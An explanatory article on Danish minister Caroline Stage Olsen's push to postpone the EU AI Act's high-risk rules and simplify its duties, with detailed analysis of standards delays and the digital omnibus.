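# Caroline Stage Olsen on simplifying the EU AI Act and the digital omnibus

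## The minister, the AI Act and the call for simpler digital rules

Caroline Stage Olsen (born 1990) is a Danish politician who served as minister for digital affairs from 29 August 2024 to 3 June 2026. She belongs to the Moderates, a centrist party led by foreign minister Lars Løkke Rasmussen. She also goes by Caroline Stage, the name she signed on her 2025 letter to parliament about Denmark's digital strategy. While she was in office, Denmark held the six-month presidency of the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states negotiate laws. In the same months, the EU began to rewrite parts of its AI Act, the regulation that sets duties for AI systems according to the risk they pose. Stage Olsen backed the Act's principles but wanted its high-risk rules to start later and parts of the EU's digital law to be simplified.

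### From government affairs to government

Before she worked for the Moderates, Stage Olsen represented organisations to governments. Her official CV, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Caroline Stage Olsen*, begins with eighteen months as a public affairs consultant at Dansk Standard, the Danish standards body. In December 2016 she moved to British American Tobacco, where she worked for just over six years, finally as senior government affairs manager for Denmark, Norway, Iceland, Greenland and the Faroe Islands. From October 2020 she also chaired Tobaksproducenterne, the Danish tobacco manufacturers' association.

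She also held elected office for part of that time, sitting on Copenhagen City Council from 2014 to 2020 for the liberal party Venstre and acting as its health spokesperson in the city. The Copenhagen Post's *Venstre politician slammed over possible conflict of interest* covered the criticism she faced after a communications adviser pointed out on Twitter that she worked for a tobacco company. She replied that she had never tried to hide the job and had herself asked the city's health administration for a ruling. Readers may want to keep her past as a corporate lobbyist in mind when she argues that rules cost companies too much, but it has no bearing on whether a particular technical standard was late.

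Caroline Stage Olsen became the Moderates' head of politics in February 2023 and Løkke Rasmussen's special adviser in July 2024. Weeks later she became a minister without holding a seat in parliament. DKNyt's *Fire nye ministre i rekordstor regering*, a report on the reshuffle, called the choice of a "spin doctor" for the post unexpected.

She spent less time actively doing the job than her dates in office suggest. She went on maternity leave in January 2026, and Christina Egelund, the minister for higher education and science, became acting digital minister on 20 January, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The minister*. B.T.'s *Tidligere moderat minister vender tilbage fra barselsorlov* (2026) reports that Stage Olsen paused her leave to campaign in the general election that March and won a seat in East Jutland with 3,751 personal votes. She was not part of the next government.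 The royal resolution of 3 June, drawn up by the prime minister's office (Statsministeriet, 2026), ended her appointment, abolished her ministry and moved its work to Egelund's. When she returned from leave in the autumn, the Moderates made her their spokesperson on defence and culture, so digital policy is no longer her brief, according to Jyllands-Posten's *Tidligere minister for Moderaterne bliver forsvarsordfører* (2026).

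### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, four weeks before Stage Olsen was appointed minister. Most of its duties did not yet apply when she took office.

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. Most systems pose little or no risk, and the Act places no specific requirements on them. Dansk Standard's *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gives spell checkers and navigation tools as examples. Limited-risk systems carry transparency duties, so a chatbot's users must be told that they are dealing with a machine. The Act bans practices at the highest level of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025, and the ninth, on "nudification" apps and similar systems, starts in December 2026.

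The dispute over postponement concerned the rules for high-risk systems, the category just below banned ones. A system can be classed as high-risk because it serves a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. It can also be classed as high-risk because it forms part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a surgical robot.

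The Act divides the duties mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its own work; the definition reproduced by Digital Policy Alert excludes people who use AI for personal purposes. If a supermarket chain hires staff using a program that ranks job applicants, the chain is the deployer and the software firm that sells the program is the provider.

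Most of the work falls on the software firm. The law firm Taylor Wessing summarises the core technical duties in *Obligations on providers*:

- The firm must run a continuous process for finding and reducing risks (Article 9).
- Its training, validation and test data must be relevant, representative and of high quality (Article 10).
- It must write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance (Article 11).
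- The system must record logs automatically, and the firm must keep them for at least six months (Article 12).

Further articles cover instructions for the deployer, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The firm needs a quality management system that covers all of this. Before selling the program, it must carry out a conformity assessment, the formal check against the Act's requirements. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark familiar from toys and electrical goods, and registers the system. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)* sets out these steps from the text of Article 16.

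Deployers have fewer duties, but some face a demanding one. Public bodies, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price certain insurance, must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they start. Nathalie Smuha describes this duty in her introduction to the Act, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. It would apply to a municipality that used the program in the example to hire care workers, but not to the supermarket chain. Under recital 171 of the text published by the Council of the EU, a person harmed by a decision can also ask for an explanation if the deployer based it mainly on the output of certain high-risk systems.

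These duties were to arrive in stages. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the original plan:

| Original date | What was to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans and the duty to promote AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots |
| 2 August 2026 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, and most of the rest of the Act |
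| 2 August 2027 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

Stage Olsen wanted to move the dates in the last two rows. The EU has since moved the high-risk dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

### Standards, and what happens when they are late

The high-risk requirements are vague as instructions to an engineer. Article 10 requires representative data but does not specify how many older applicants the software firm's training set needs, or which test would show whether the program marks them down.

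EU lawmakers left this gap on purpose. Since 1985 they have tended to write only "essential requirements" into product law and leave the technical detail to European standards, as the European Ombudsman describes in its account of how the AI standards are developed. A standard that supplies this detail for a particular EU law is called a harmonised standard.

The Commission first requests a standard from the European standardisation organisations, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national bodies such as Dansk Standard. Experts on a joint committee write a draft, the public comments on it, and the national bodies vote. After publication, the Commission checks the standard against the Act. If it is satisfied, it lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The standard offers legal protection only once it is listed, though engineers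 may find it useful before then.

Under Article 40, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, authorities must presume that a system built to a listed standard meets the Act's requirements, "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". A standard on logging therefore gives a firm no presumption of conformity with its data duties. An authority can still try to prove that a system covered by the presumption breaks the law, but the burden of proof is on the authority.

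No company has to use a harmonised standard. The software firm could work out for itself what "representative" means, document its reasoning and defend it if an inspector disagrees. A large company with a legal department might manage that, but a firm with twelve employees would probably pay consultants to interpret the term, and might have to redo the work if the standard later defined it differently. For biometric systems, Article 43 of the Act allows a provider that has applied the harmonised standards to carry out its own conformity assessment, while a provider with no such standards or official substitute to apply must pay for an outside assessor.

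The long delay was a real problem. The Commission had first asked for the AI standards by the end of April 2025, but none had been published by 10 July 2026, about three weeks before the high-risk rules were originally due to begin. Dansk Standard reported that day that the standard on quality management had passed its final vote and would probably come out that summer, the first of the set to do so. The drafts on risk management and cybersecurity were open for public comment until 30 July, and Dansk Standard expected consultations on the drafts on bias and data quality in September. If the original date had held, a provider of hiring software would have had to meet Articles 9 and 10 without a finished European standard for either.

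EU lawmakers accepted the point. The second recital of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act, attributes "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected" to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Late standards are a reason to delay a duty but not to drop it, and the pressure to change the duties themselves came from elsewhere.

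### Why simplification rose up the agenda

Eleven days after Stage Olsen took office, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had asked for. Draghi argued that Europe was falling behind the United States, above all in technology, and that its own rules were one of several causes. He counted around 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states. He said small firms suffer most because understanding a law costs them almost as much as it costs a large company.

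The Commission that took office in December 2024 responded to the complaint with numerical targets. By the end of its term in 2029, it wants to cut administrative burdens by at least 25% for all companies and at least 35% for small and medium-sized ones. The targets cover the recurring cost of tasks such as reporting, record-keeping and filling in forms. They do not measure how the paperwork benefits the public, so a log that nobody reads counts the same as one that later provides evidence of discrimination by a hiring program. A percentage target is useful for getting a large bureaucracy to act, but it is a poor guide to what to cut because it is set before anyone decides which duties are wasteful.

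Postponement does little to meet such targets, because it spares companies the cost of the duties for only a year or two, after which they pay the same amount annually. To lower the recurring burden, lawmakers have to simplify the rules, which means changing or removing duties with the stated aim of reaching the same objective at lower cost. Politicians in 2025, including Stage Olsen, often asked for both postponement and simplification, but someone can consistently support either without the other.

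The Commission's main proposal for simplifying digital law was the digital omnibus, published on 19 November 2025. An omnibus amends several laws together, and Parliament and the Council could adopt this one as legislation. It had two parts. The AI omnibus dealt with the AI Act, and the data omnibus dealt with the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and other rules on data, privacy and cybersecurity. The Commission also began a digital fitness check, a wider review of how the EU's digital laws work together. The review changes no law itself, but the Commission may base later proposals on the evidence it gathers. A minister who called the omnibus a first step could therefore be asking for much more than it contained.

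### What a Council presidency can do

Denmark held the Council presidency from 1 July to 31 December 2025. The country holding the presidency sets much of the agenda for ministers' meetings. Its officials chair most of the working parties where national experts review proposals article by article, and they draft the compromise texts that other governments accept or dispute. Once the Council has a common position, the presidency negotiates with the European Parliament on the Council's behalf. How quickly a proposal moves therefore depends partly on the presidency's skill and interest.

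The presidency cannot propose the law. In this field that right belongs to the Commission, and Denmark could only urge it to act. The presidency also cannot decide anything alone, because the Council adopts laws like the AI Act by a qualified majority, normally 55% of member states with 65% of the EU's population, and Parliament must agree to the same text. Each presidency lasts only six months. Seven countries held it between the Commission's proposal for the AI Act in April 2021 and the Council's final approval, which European Sources Online dates to 21 May 2024. Denmark had six weeks left when the digital omnibus appeared.

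Stage Olsen's clearest chance to use her control of the agenda came on 9 and 10 October 2025, when she chaired an informal meeting of the EU's telecommunications ministers in Horsens, Jutland. She gave both main debates to the protection of children online. Simplification was one of the questions in a lunch discussion of digital sovereignty (Europe's control over the technology it depends on). The presidency's summary, *Outcomes of discussions during the informal meeting of Telecommunications Ministers* (Council of the EU, 2025), reports broad support for removing unnecessary burdens and describes the omnibus as "eagerly awaited across Europe". Because the summary is the chair's account of what 27 governments thought, it does not establish her own opinion or Denmark's national position, even if all three agree.

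A minister can also exert influence less formally. Stage Olsen's official calendar, Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Officielle aktiviteter 2025* (2026), lists a meeting on 3 November with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of digital policy, sixteen days before the omnibus came out. Three days before meeting Virkkunen, she met Amazon's vice-president for EU public policy. The calendar does not list a subject for either meeting.

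Caroline Stage Olsen did not attend the formal meeting of telecommunications ministers on 5 December, the first after the omnibus appeared. Her ministry's travel accounts, *Udgifter til tjenesterejser 2025* (2026), mark the trip to Brussels as cancelled, and the Council of the EU's *List of participants* (2025) lists Torsten Schack Pedersen, the minister for resilience and preparedness, for Denmark.

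## Postponing the high-risk rules: her conditions and reasons

By the time of the December meeting that she missed, Stage Olsen had been talking about a later start for the high-risk rules for seven months. People in Brussels used "pause", "stop the clock" and "moratorium" almost interchangeably that year, so it is easy to credit her with a demand she had turned down. Four different requests were in circulation:

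- Conditional postponement: the high-risk rules start later if the standards are late, and on time if they are not.
- Fixed extension: the start date moves by a set period, whatever happens to the standards in the meantime.
- Moratorium on the AI Act: the EU stops applying the Act in general, including parts that do not need the missing standards.
- Moratorium on new digital laws: the EU stops proposing new rules, and the AI Act carries on as planned.

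A politician can hold several of these positions at once. Bavaria's digital minister, for example, proposed a moratorium on the AI Act in May 2025 and also wants no new AI rules until the existing ones are uniform and workable, according to the Bavarian government (2026). Stage Olsen first supported a conditional postponement and rejected a moratorium on the Act. By October her government was asking for a fixed extension. The only evidence that she wanted a moratorium on new laws is one news article.

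### Her answers to parliament in May

In April 2025 Jeppe Søe, a member of the Danish parliament who belonged to no party group, asked Caroline Stage Olsen whether she would discuss pausing the EU's AI rules with her European colleagues. She replied on 9 May in the Danish Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Svar på spørgsmål fra Jeppe Søe (UFG) stillet den 4. april 2025* (2025). She supported the Act's principles and thought its overall structure was good, but she was open to simplifying it, which could include moving the application dates if "standards etc." were not ready in time. She also preferred that the EU concentrate on applying and enforcing existing rules rather than starting new ones, though she did not call for a moratorium.

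Alexander Ryle of the free-market party Liberal Alliance pressed Stage Olsen further, pointing out that Siemens, in The Economist, had called for an outright moratorium on the EU's AI rules. On 21 May, in *Svar på spørgsmål fra Alexander Ryle (LA) stillet den 25. april 2025* (2025), she repeated that she was ready to postpone if the standards were late, but said a moratorium would create more uncertainty. In another answer to Ryle (2025) the same day, she was open to postponing "certain parts" of the Act. She doubted that Siemens was right, because companies needed clear rules and progress before they would invest.

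Ryle had asked in that second question about a "digital moratorium", but she answered only about the AI Act, so her May answers do not rule out a halt to new digital laws. A week later she came a little closer to wanting one. The Commission had decided to withdraw two old proposals, on AI liability and electronic privacy, and she told parliament's Europe Committee that it was good to see the Commission put a brake on the "law mill", according to the minutes in Folketinget's *Referat af 33. europaudvalgsmøde* (2025). One of her reasons for dropping the liability proposal was that the AI Act had made it superfluous, which suggests that she did not want the Act itself halted.

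She did not tell parliament how many standards had to be late to justify a postponement, who would decide that they were late, or how long the postponement would last. A company planning for August 2026 could not have worked out a new date from anything she said in May.

### The ministers' meeting of 6 June

Poland still held the Council presidency when the telecommunications ministers met in Luxembourg on 6 June. It had circulated a list of simplification ideas, *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (Council of the EU, 2025). One idea was to copy the "stop-the-clock" device the EU had just used for sustainability rules and postpone digital laws when compliance tools such as standards were not available. Poland credited the ideas to stakeholders. In April it had held a round table with the Commission and 13 industry associations, and it listed no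 consumer or civil rights group among the participants.

The ministers who spoke disagreed. Andrews reported in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* that Jan Kavalírek, Czechia's deputy industry minister, wanted two more years for every part of the Act that did not yet apply. Germany was open to an extension. Spain's minister, Oscar López Águeda, supported simpler rules but not deregulation, and said the task was "synchronizing our clocks". Two weeks later, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries asked for their wish-list for 'simplification' of digital rules* that most governments had kept quiet because they had not had time to agree a position at home.

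The German technology site heise online reported in *AI Regulation* that Stage Olsen went much further than Germany, calling for a general moratorium on new rules in the digital sector and wanting to reform the GDPR instead. If that is right, she asked for a halt to new laws rather than to the AI Act, which does not contradict what she had told Ryle.

It may not be quite right. *EU data protection rules should be simplified, Danish minister says* (Brandstätter and Newman, 2025) quotes her complaint at the same meeting that the GDPR "creates enormous burdens", but the published part of the article does not mention a moratorium. The Dutch government's account, *Raad voor Vervoer, Telecommunicatie en Energie* (Karremans and van Marum, 2025), and the Finnish one, *Televiestintäneuvosto 6.6.2025* (Kaivola and Simpura, 2025), do not mention one either. These two omissions prove little, since both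 governments summarised the simplification debate without naming most of the speakers.

The Dutch account of another agenda item gives a better reason for doubt. At the same meeting, Denmark and five other countries presented a paper asking the Commission to set a minimum age for social media, legislate against addictive design and make age checks compulsory. These would be new and fairly heavy digital rules. Stage Olsen probably wanted to stop new burdens on ordinary businesses, and heise's reporter may have shortened that into a broader claim.

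### From "if" to "at least a year"

Her ministry, the Danish Ministry of Digital Affairs, put the condition to the Commission in *Comments on the upcoming Apply AI Strategy*, its contribution to a Commission plan for getting companies and public bodies to use AI. The heading of the first recommendation includes the words "stop the clock", but the text below it shows that the ministry wanted to postpone the high-risk duties only if the standards were not "finalised and approved in due time".

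The comments are undated. The ministry's officials finished them after 29 April 2025, since they mention a Danish paper handed over that day, and before the Commission published the strategy on 8 October. The Europe Committee filed the comments as annex 601, five numbers after the minutes of its 28 May meeting. The officials most likely wrote them in late spring or early summer, which would be close to the time of her answers in parliament.

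On 3 July, nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies, including Siemens, Philips, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop", as Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported. The request covered the rules for general-purpose models as well as the high-risk rules, so it went further than late high-risk standards could justify.

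About two weeks later, Stage Olsen told Kroet (2025) in an interview, *EU should simplify its AI Act and digital rulebook, says Danish minister*, that there were "no sacred cows" in digital regulation and that companies should not have to spend a lot of money on unnecessary implementation. She also denied that American pressure was behind the idea of reviewing the Act, though she said Europe had to keep up with the United States. Kroet does not quote her on the two-year request.

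On 22 September, Yvo Volman, the Commission's director for data, told a European Parliament committee that the Commission was not considering an "overall moratorium on the AI Act". His quoted words exclude only a general pause, which Stage Olsen had also rejected, though Kroet, in *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*, reported them as a refusal of any pause. Two months later, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

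By October she no longer attached an "if" to her case for a pause. On 10 October, the second day of the ministers' meeting in Horsens, she told Agence Europe that a pause was legitimate because the standards were late. "It's our fault if we're not ready," she said (Stieffatre, *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*). She also placed the pause at "the very heart" of simplification, though it is hard to see how, since a pause leaves the recurring cost unchanged.

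The headline on that interview attributes her view to the Danish presidency. The presidency had only asked member states, in a discussion note of 23 September, whether late standards could justify a pause, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act*.

Four days after the interview, the Danish Government (2025) responded to the Commission's call for evidence on the omnibus. It asked for the high-risk deadlines to move by "at least a year" through an amendment to Article 113, which sets the Act's dates. This minimum extension was fixed, so companies would have received the extra year even if the standards bodies had caught up by Christmas. As before, the government asked only about high-risk systems and said it wanted to keep the Act's fundamental objectives.

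### Testing the case for a year

The government argued that companies depend heavily on standards and guidance to comply, and that both are late, the standards by at least a year. It said the lawmakers who negotiated the Act expected companies to have time to adapt once the standards existed. If the duties start earlier, it argued, companies will face disproportionate costs without knowing whether they have done enough.

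Compliance depends on standards in practice but not in law, so Stage Olsen exaggerated when she asked Agence Europe's reporter, "if they can't comply, what's the point?" The government's phrase "depends heavily" is fairer, especially for small providers. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) took her stronger position, arguing that compliance was not realistic without standards, guidance and working authorities. DIGITALEUROPE is a trade association for technology companies, which would have borne the cost of complying.

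The government was right that the standards were late, and if anything it was too hopeful about them. It also called the Commission's guidelines "significantly delayed" without saying which ones it meant, but the Commission still had almost four months, until February 2026, to meet the Article 6 deadline for explaining which systems count as high-risk.

The claim about time to adapt can be checked against the original dates. Companies would have had about 15 months between the standards' April 2025 deadline and the start of the rules for uses such as hiring, and 27 months for AI in regulated products. If the standards are exactly a year late, a one-year delay restores those gaps, which is presumably where the Danish figure came from.

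Now suppose that the standards bodies approve the standard on data quality on 1 December 2026. A twelve-person firm that sells hiring software and a manufacturer of surgical robots would have this much time to apply it:

| Start of the rules | Hiring software | Surgical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Original date | None; the rules began four months earlier | 8 months |
| One-year extension | 8 months | 20 months |
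| Two-year extension, as Czechia proposed | 20 months | 32 months |
| Time under the original plan | 15 months | 27 months |

A one-year extension would give the software firm little more than half the planned time, while the Czech extension would give it five months more than planned. The date the EU eventually adopted for such software, 2 December 2027, gives it a year. All these figures slightly overstate the time available because they leave out the time the Commission needs to check and list the standard. The manufacturer would have had eight months even under the original date, so the case for delay was always weaker for products, but Denmark asked for the same extension for both.

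Denmark's appeal to the negotiations has another weakness. Kai Zenner, chief of staff to the German member of the European Parliament Axel Voss, told Andrews in an interview that Voss and others had warned during the talks that the deadlines were too short. The lawmakers kept the deadlines anyway. They also wrote a remedy for late standards into the Act. Article 41 lets the Commission issue its own technical rules, called "common specifications", when the standards bodies miss a deadline, and a company that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity. Drafting these rules would also have taken time, so delay may still have been more practical, but the government did not discuss the alternative.

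The premise about cost is plausible but unmeasured. In the same response, the government put the yearly cost of GDPR compliance for Danish companies at close to €2 billion, but it did not estimate what companies would waste by preparing for the AI Act without standards. Some of that work will be needed under any standard, such as recording where training data came from or testing whether a program marks down older applicants. Companies risk wasting the money they spend on guessing the required format and threshold.

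### What delay costs other people

Even if all four premises hold, they establish only that delay helps companies. Someone also has to weigh the effects on the people the software assesses. During an extra year, providers could sell hiring software without the Act requiring them to examine its training data for bias. A rejected applicant could still sue under discrimination law, but would first have to suspect discrimination. The government's two paragraphs mention providers, deployers, small firms and the uptake of AI, but not applicants.

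In July, more than 50 civil society groups, including Access Now and the European consumer organisation BEUC, had backed EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). They warned that a delay would undermine key accountability mechanisms, Kroet (2025) reported in *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act*.

A delay can also make a longer one more likely. The digital rights group CDT Europe held a round table on 22 September with regulators, NGOs and several member states. In its report, which Stieffatre summarised, CDT Europe described a "vicious circle" in which governments that expect a pause put off appointing the authorities meant to enforce the Act. Some of the member states present wanted the high-risk duties suspended, but CDT Europe stressed that any pause should be "limited and targeted".

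The day after the round table, 31 organisations complained in EDRi's *Open Letter* (2025) that almost no member state had met the deadline for naming its authorities. Governments often miss EU deadlines, so talk of a pause may not have caused this lateness. Whatever the cause, it became one of the EU's stated reasons for the delay it adopted in 2026.

At the June meeting, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen did not rule out postponing parts of the Act, but she said the discussion had already made companies less willing to engage with the process. The Finnish officials Kaivola and Simpura recorded her point more bluntly, writing that companies' commitment to complying had already weakened. Neither their record nor the press reports include data on this, but a possible delay does give firms a reason to wait. If the deadline moves, a firm that hired a compliance team in 2025 will have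 taken on an expense that a competitor put off.

This objection should have troubled Stage Olsen, because she had made it herself when she told Ryle that a moratorium would create uncertainty. Her own conditional postponement left companies unsure whether the date would move, and by how much. A fixed extension creates less uncertainty, but Denmark reduced this benefit by asking in the same document for changes to the duties themselves. A provider that thinks lawmakers may soon cut its documentation duties has a good reason to leave that work until last, and may then be no better prepared for the new deadline than it was for the old one.

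The Danish government answered the worry that one delay would lead to another by arguing that a limited extension would maintain "constructive pressure" on the standards bodies to finish quickly. An open-ended pause would apply less pressure. But the standards bodies had missed their April 2025 deadline while the August 2026 start date was fixed in law, and companies, not the standards bodies, bear the consequences when a standard is late. Bologa, in *The Washington Effect*, argued that a delay would be politically credible only if it required visible progress on standards, inspectors and national authorities. Denmark attached no such milestones to its request, and by asking for "at least" a year, it signalled to the standards bodies that they might get longer.

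## Which rules Denmark wanted to simplify, and what protection would change

The extra year was one of seven requests about the AI Act in the Danish government's October response, and the other six concerned the duties themselves. Denmark presented these six as ways to reach the same objectives with less work, but several would have removed checks that companies must make before they use AI on people.

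### Her own account of the balance

In April 2025, Jeppe Søe asked Stage Olsen whether the coming review should cover large parts of the Act so that it would not hinder innovation. According to the Danish Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Svar på spørgsmål fra Jeppe Søe (UFG)* (2025), she replied that Denmark backed the Act as a framework for responsible and trustworthy AI, and that Danish companies would benefit from having the same rules across Europe. She wanted the fitness check to strengthen innovation while respecting citizens' fundamental rights and safety.

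Søe also asked whether the EU had legislated too quickly. In another *Svar på spørgsmål fra Jeppe Søe (UFG)*, Stage (2025) did not concede that it had. She said the Act gave companies and citizens necessary security, but that the EU should stay flexible enough to keep up with the technology. She does not explain in either answer what she would do when innovation and safeguards conflict, for example when a bank has to study how its software treats loan applicants before using it.

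In her July interview with Kroet, she also wanted the omnibus to cover the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms deal with illegal content and other risks, as well as the AI Act. Where the EU could make rules easier to interpret or demand fewer reports, she said, "it would be stupid not to do so". She denied that American pressure was the reason, saying that Europe should simplify "for our own sake, not for others" and that foreign companies would still have to follow European rules. The October response fits that account, since the government justified its requests mainly by the costs for European companies. Some of the requests would also have benefited American firms selling AI in Europe.

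That same week, Kroet reported, Stage Olsen told members of the European Parliament that protecting minors online was her top priority, and she repeated Denmark's June call for compulsory age checks. Online services would have to build or buy tools for these checks, so she was willing to impose costs on companies when she thought a rule protected someone. Judging her government's requests on the AI Act therefore requires knowing whether the duties it wanted to cut protected anyone.

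On 10 October she told MLex that the omnibus should make the GDPR and the AI Act more coherent and easier to apply across member states (Brandstätter, 2025, *GDPR, AI Act top priorities for Danish minister in EU simplification push*). Four days later her government asked the Commission, in a consultation response, to delete several duties. The response is a government paper, but she signed the letter that sent it to parliament's digital committee (Stage, 2025, *Orientering om høringssvar vedr. den digitale omnibus*).

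Her officials attached a two-page summary, the Danish Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Orienteringsnotat til Folketingets Europaudvalg om den digitale omnibus* (2025). Its paragraph on the AI Act covers the burden on small firms, the delay and the overlap with the GDPR. The officials left out the request to exempt companies from assessing their effect on fundamental rights, so a member of parliament had to read the full English response to find it.

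### Lighter duties for small companies

Under Article 11, the provider of a high-risk system must write its technical documentation before selling the system and keep it up to date. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form. The Danish Government wanted these companies to provide documentation only on request, because preparing and maintaining it takes "substantial ongoing administrative effort".

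Denmark may have meant that small firms should hand over their documentation only when an authority asks, which would change little because Article 21 already works that way. It could also have meant that firms need not write the documentation until then, which would remove a check made before sale. The complaint about the effort of preparing documents suggests the second reading, although the government also said that its change would preserve accountability.

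Under the second reading, an authority investigating a two-year-old system might receive an account that the provider had just reconstructed from memory. The engineer who chose the training data might have left by then. Most providers of Annex III systems also carry out their own conformity assessment by examining the technical documentation, so a firm that had not yet written any would have little to examine.

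Denmark also wanted to relax the rules on quality management, the internal procedures a provider uses to keep its system compliant. Article 63 lets microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees, meet some parts of this duty in a simplified way. Denmark asked to extend that relief to all small and medium-sized companies, which have up to 249 employees. It called this a "narrowly scoped exemption".

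The government gave the cost of post-market monitoring, the provider's duty to collect information on how its system performs after sale, as one reason for the change. But the second paragraph of Article 63 still requires microenterprises to do this monitoring in full, so extending the first paragraph would not have removed the cost. The quality-management request is easier to defend. The Act already requires providers to scale these procedures to their size, and a firm with thirty employees can control changes to its software without the committees that a multinational might need.

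Denmark's main argument for both requests was that small firms' systems are "unlikely" to be used as widely as larger providers' systems, and so are unlikely to pose the same level of risk. The number of people affected does matter, because if two hiring programs make the same mistake equally often, the one that ranks a million applicants does more damage than the one that ranks a thousand.

A provider's size is a poor guide to how many people its system affects. Software costs little to copy, and a company with twenty employees can sell a program to a bank with two million customers. An error is also just as serious for the person refused a loan when the provider is small. Denmark could have tied the relief to the number of people a system assesses, which would have matched its argument about risk much better.

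AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, which represents employees, makes a similar objection in *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026). Responding to the Commission's later proposal to extend small-company relief to somewhat larger firms, it argued that the Act is a product safety law and should focus mainly on the system's risk rather than the company's size. Denmark's October paper contains a partial answer: duties should be proportionate to the provider's resources as well as to the risk. That is a fair reason to give small firms shorter forms or free help, because fixed costs weigh more heavily on them, but it does not show that their customers need less protection.

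### Fundamental rights: checking first or supervising later

Denmark's most consequential request concerned Article 27, which requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The deployer must describe how it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect and what harm they might suffer. It must also set out who will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It must then send the results to the market surveillance authority, which checks whether AI systems comply with the Act.

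Denmark wanted to remove this duty for companies. It argued that the assessment overlaps with Article 35 of the GDPR and heavily burdens companies, "especially SMEs", that lack the expertise.

Article 27 covers fewer companies than this suggests. The only companies that must carry out the assessment are those that score credit, price life or health insurance, or provide public services. These could include a small private school or care home, but most small companies are not covered. Denmark also said deployers must complete the assessment before "placing a system on the market", a step that providers take.

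The assessment required by Article 27 of the AI Act overlaps with one in the GDPR. Article 35 of the GDPR requires an organisation to assess risks to people's rights before it processes personal data in a way likely to create a high risk, and automated credit scoring will usually qualify. But EU lawmakers had already dealt with much of the duplication. Where the data protection assessment already meets one of Article 27's requirements, the new assessment only has to complement it, so a bank can reuse its work and add what is missing. The bank must also notify the market surveillance authority of the results, whereas the GDPR requires it to consult the data protection authority only when a high risk remains.

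In the same paper, Denmark proposed a milder remedy for the public sector, asking the Commission for guidance that would combine the assessments under the AI Act, the GDPR and the EU's cybersecurity rules into a single method. Companies could have used the same method, which would have reduced duplication while keeping the check.

Denmark proposed to replace the companies' own assessments with monitoring by the authorities named under Article 77, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, once a system was on the market. It called this "more efficient and reliable". The argument has some merit, because a bank has an interest in concluding that its own software is fair, and an outside authority is less likely to accept a boilerplate assessment.

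But the bank has to consider harm before it scores the first applicant, while an equality body may hear of a problem only after hundreds of refusals. Rejected applicants would also struggle to notice and report one, since each sees only their own decision and only the bank can compare them all. Denmark compared its model to how market surveillance authorities supervise the Act's other duties, but those authorities supervise companies that have also had to check their own products before selling them.

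Two of Denmark's other requests would have made the authorities' job harder. Article 77 gives them access to documents that companies create under the Act. Removing the Article 27 assessment would have taken away the document most relevant to their work, and letting small providers write technical documentation later would have left the authorities with even fewer documents to consult.

Denmark also asked to delete Article 3(49)(c), which counts breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights as "serious incidents". Providers must normally report such incidents to the market surveillance authority within 15 days of learning of them, and Article 73 requires that authority to then inform the Article 77 bodies. Denmark thus wanted these bodies to take over from the companies' own assessments while removing the provision through which the bodies learn of violations.

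Its reason was that other laws already punish such breaches and that many reports of minor breaches would draw attention away from serious ones. The worry about volume is reasonable, because the definition sets no minimum for how many people a breach must affect or how badly. Lawmakers could have added one. Penalties in other laws do not replace reports, because an authority can only punish a breach it knows about.

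National authorities were also poorly prepared to take on more work, since most governments were already late in naming those that would enforce the Act. Denmark did not say what new powers, staff or money its model would need.

### Registration, staff training and guidance

Article 49 requires providers of most Annex III systems to register them in an EU database before sale. Denmark wanted to drop this duty or limit it to essential, non-sensitive information, because it saw no clear benefit for users or regulators. It said companies would ideally put the information in a digital product passport, an electronic record that the EU is introducing for goods such as batteries.

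Registration adds little work for a company that has otherwise complied with the Act. The Act asks for about a dozen items, including the system's purpose, the countries where it is available, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. The provider has to write the last two anyway, so Denmark's complaint about repetition had some merit. But the database is public for most of these systems, and a journalist or equality body could use it to find out which credit-scoring products are on sale. Deleting Article 49 would end that benefit, and a passport would preserve it only if the public could search it.

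Denmark's first option would have removed registration for systems that everyone agrees are high-risk. The Commission proposed a narrower cut. Under the original Act, a provider that decides its Annex III system is not high-risk must still register it, and the Commission wanted to end that requirement. AK Europa objected that this would reduce transparency and public accountability.

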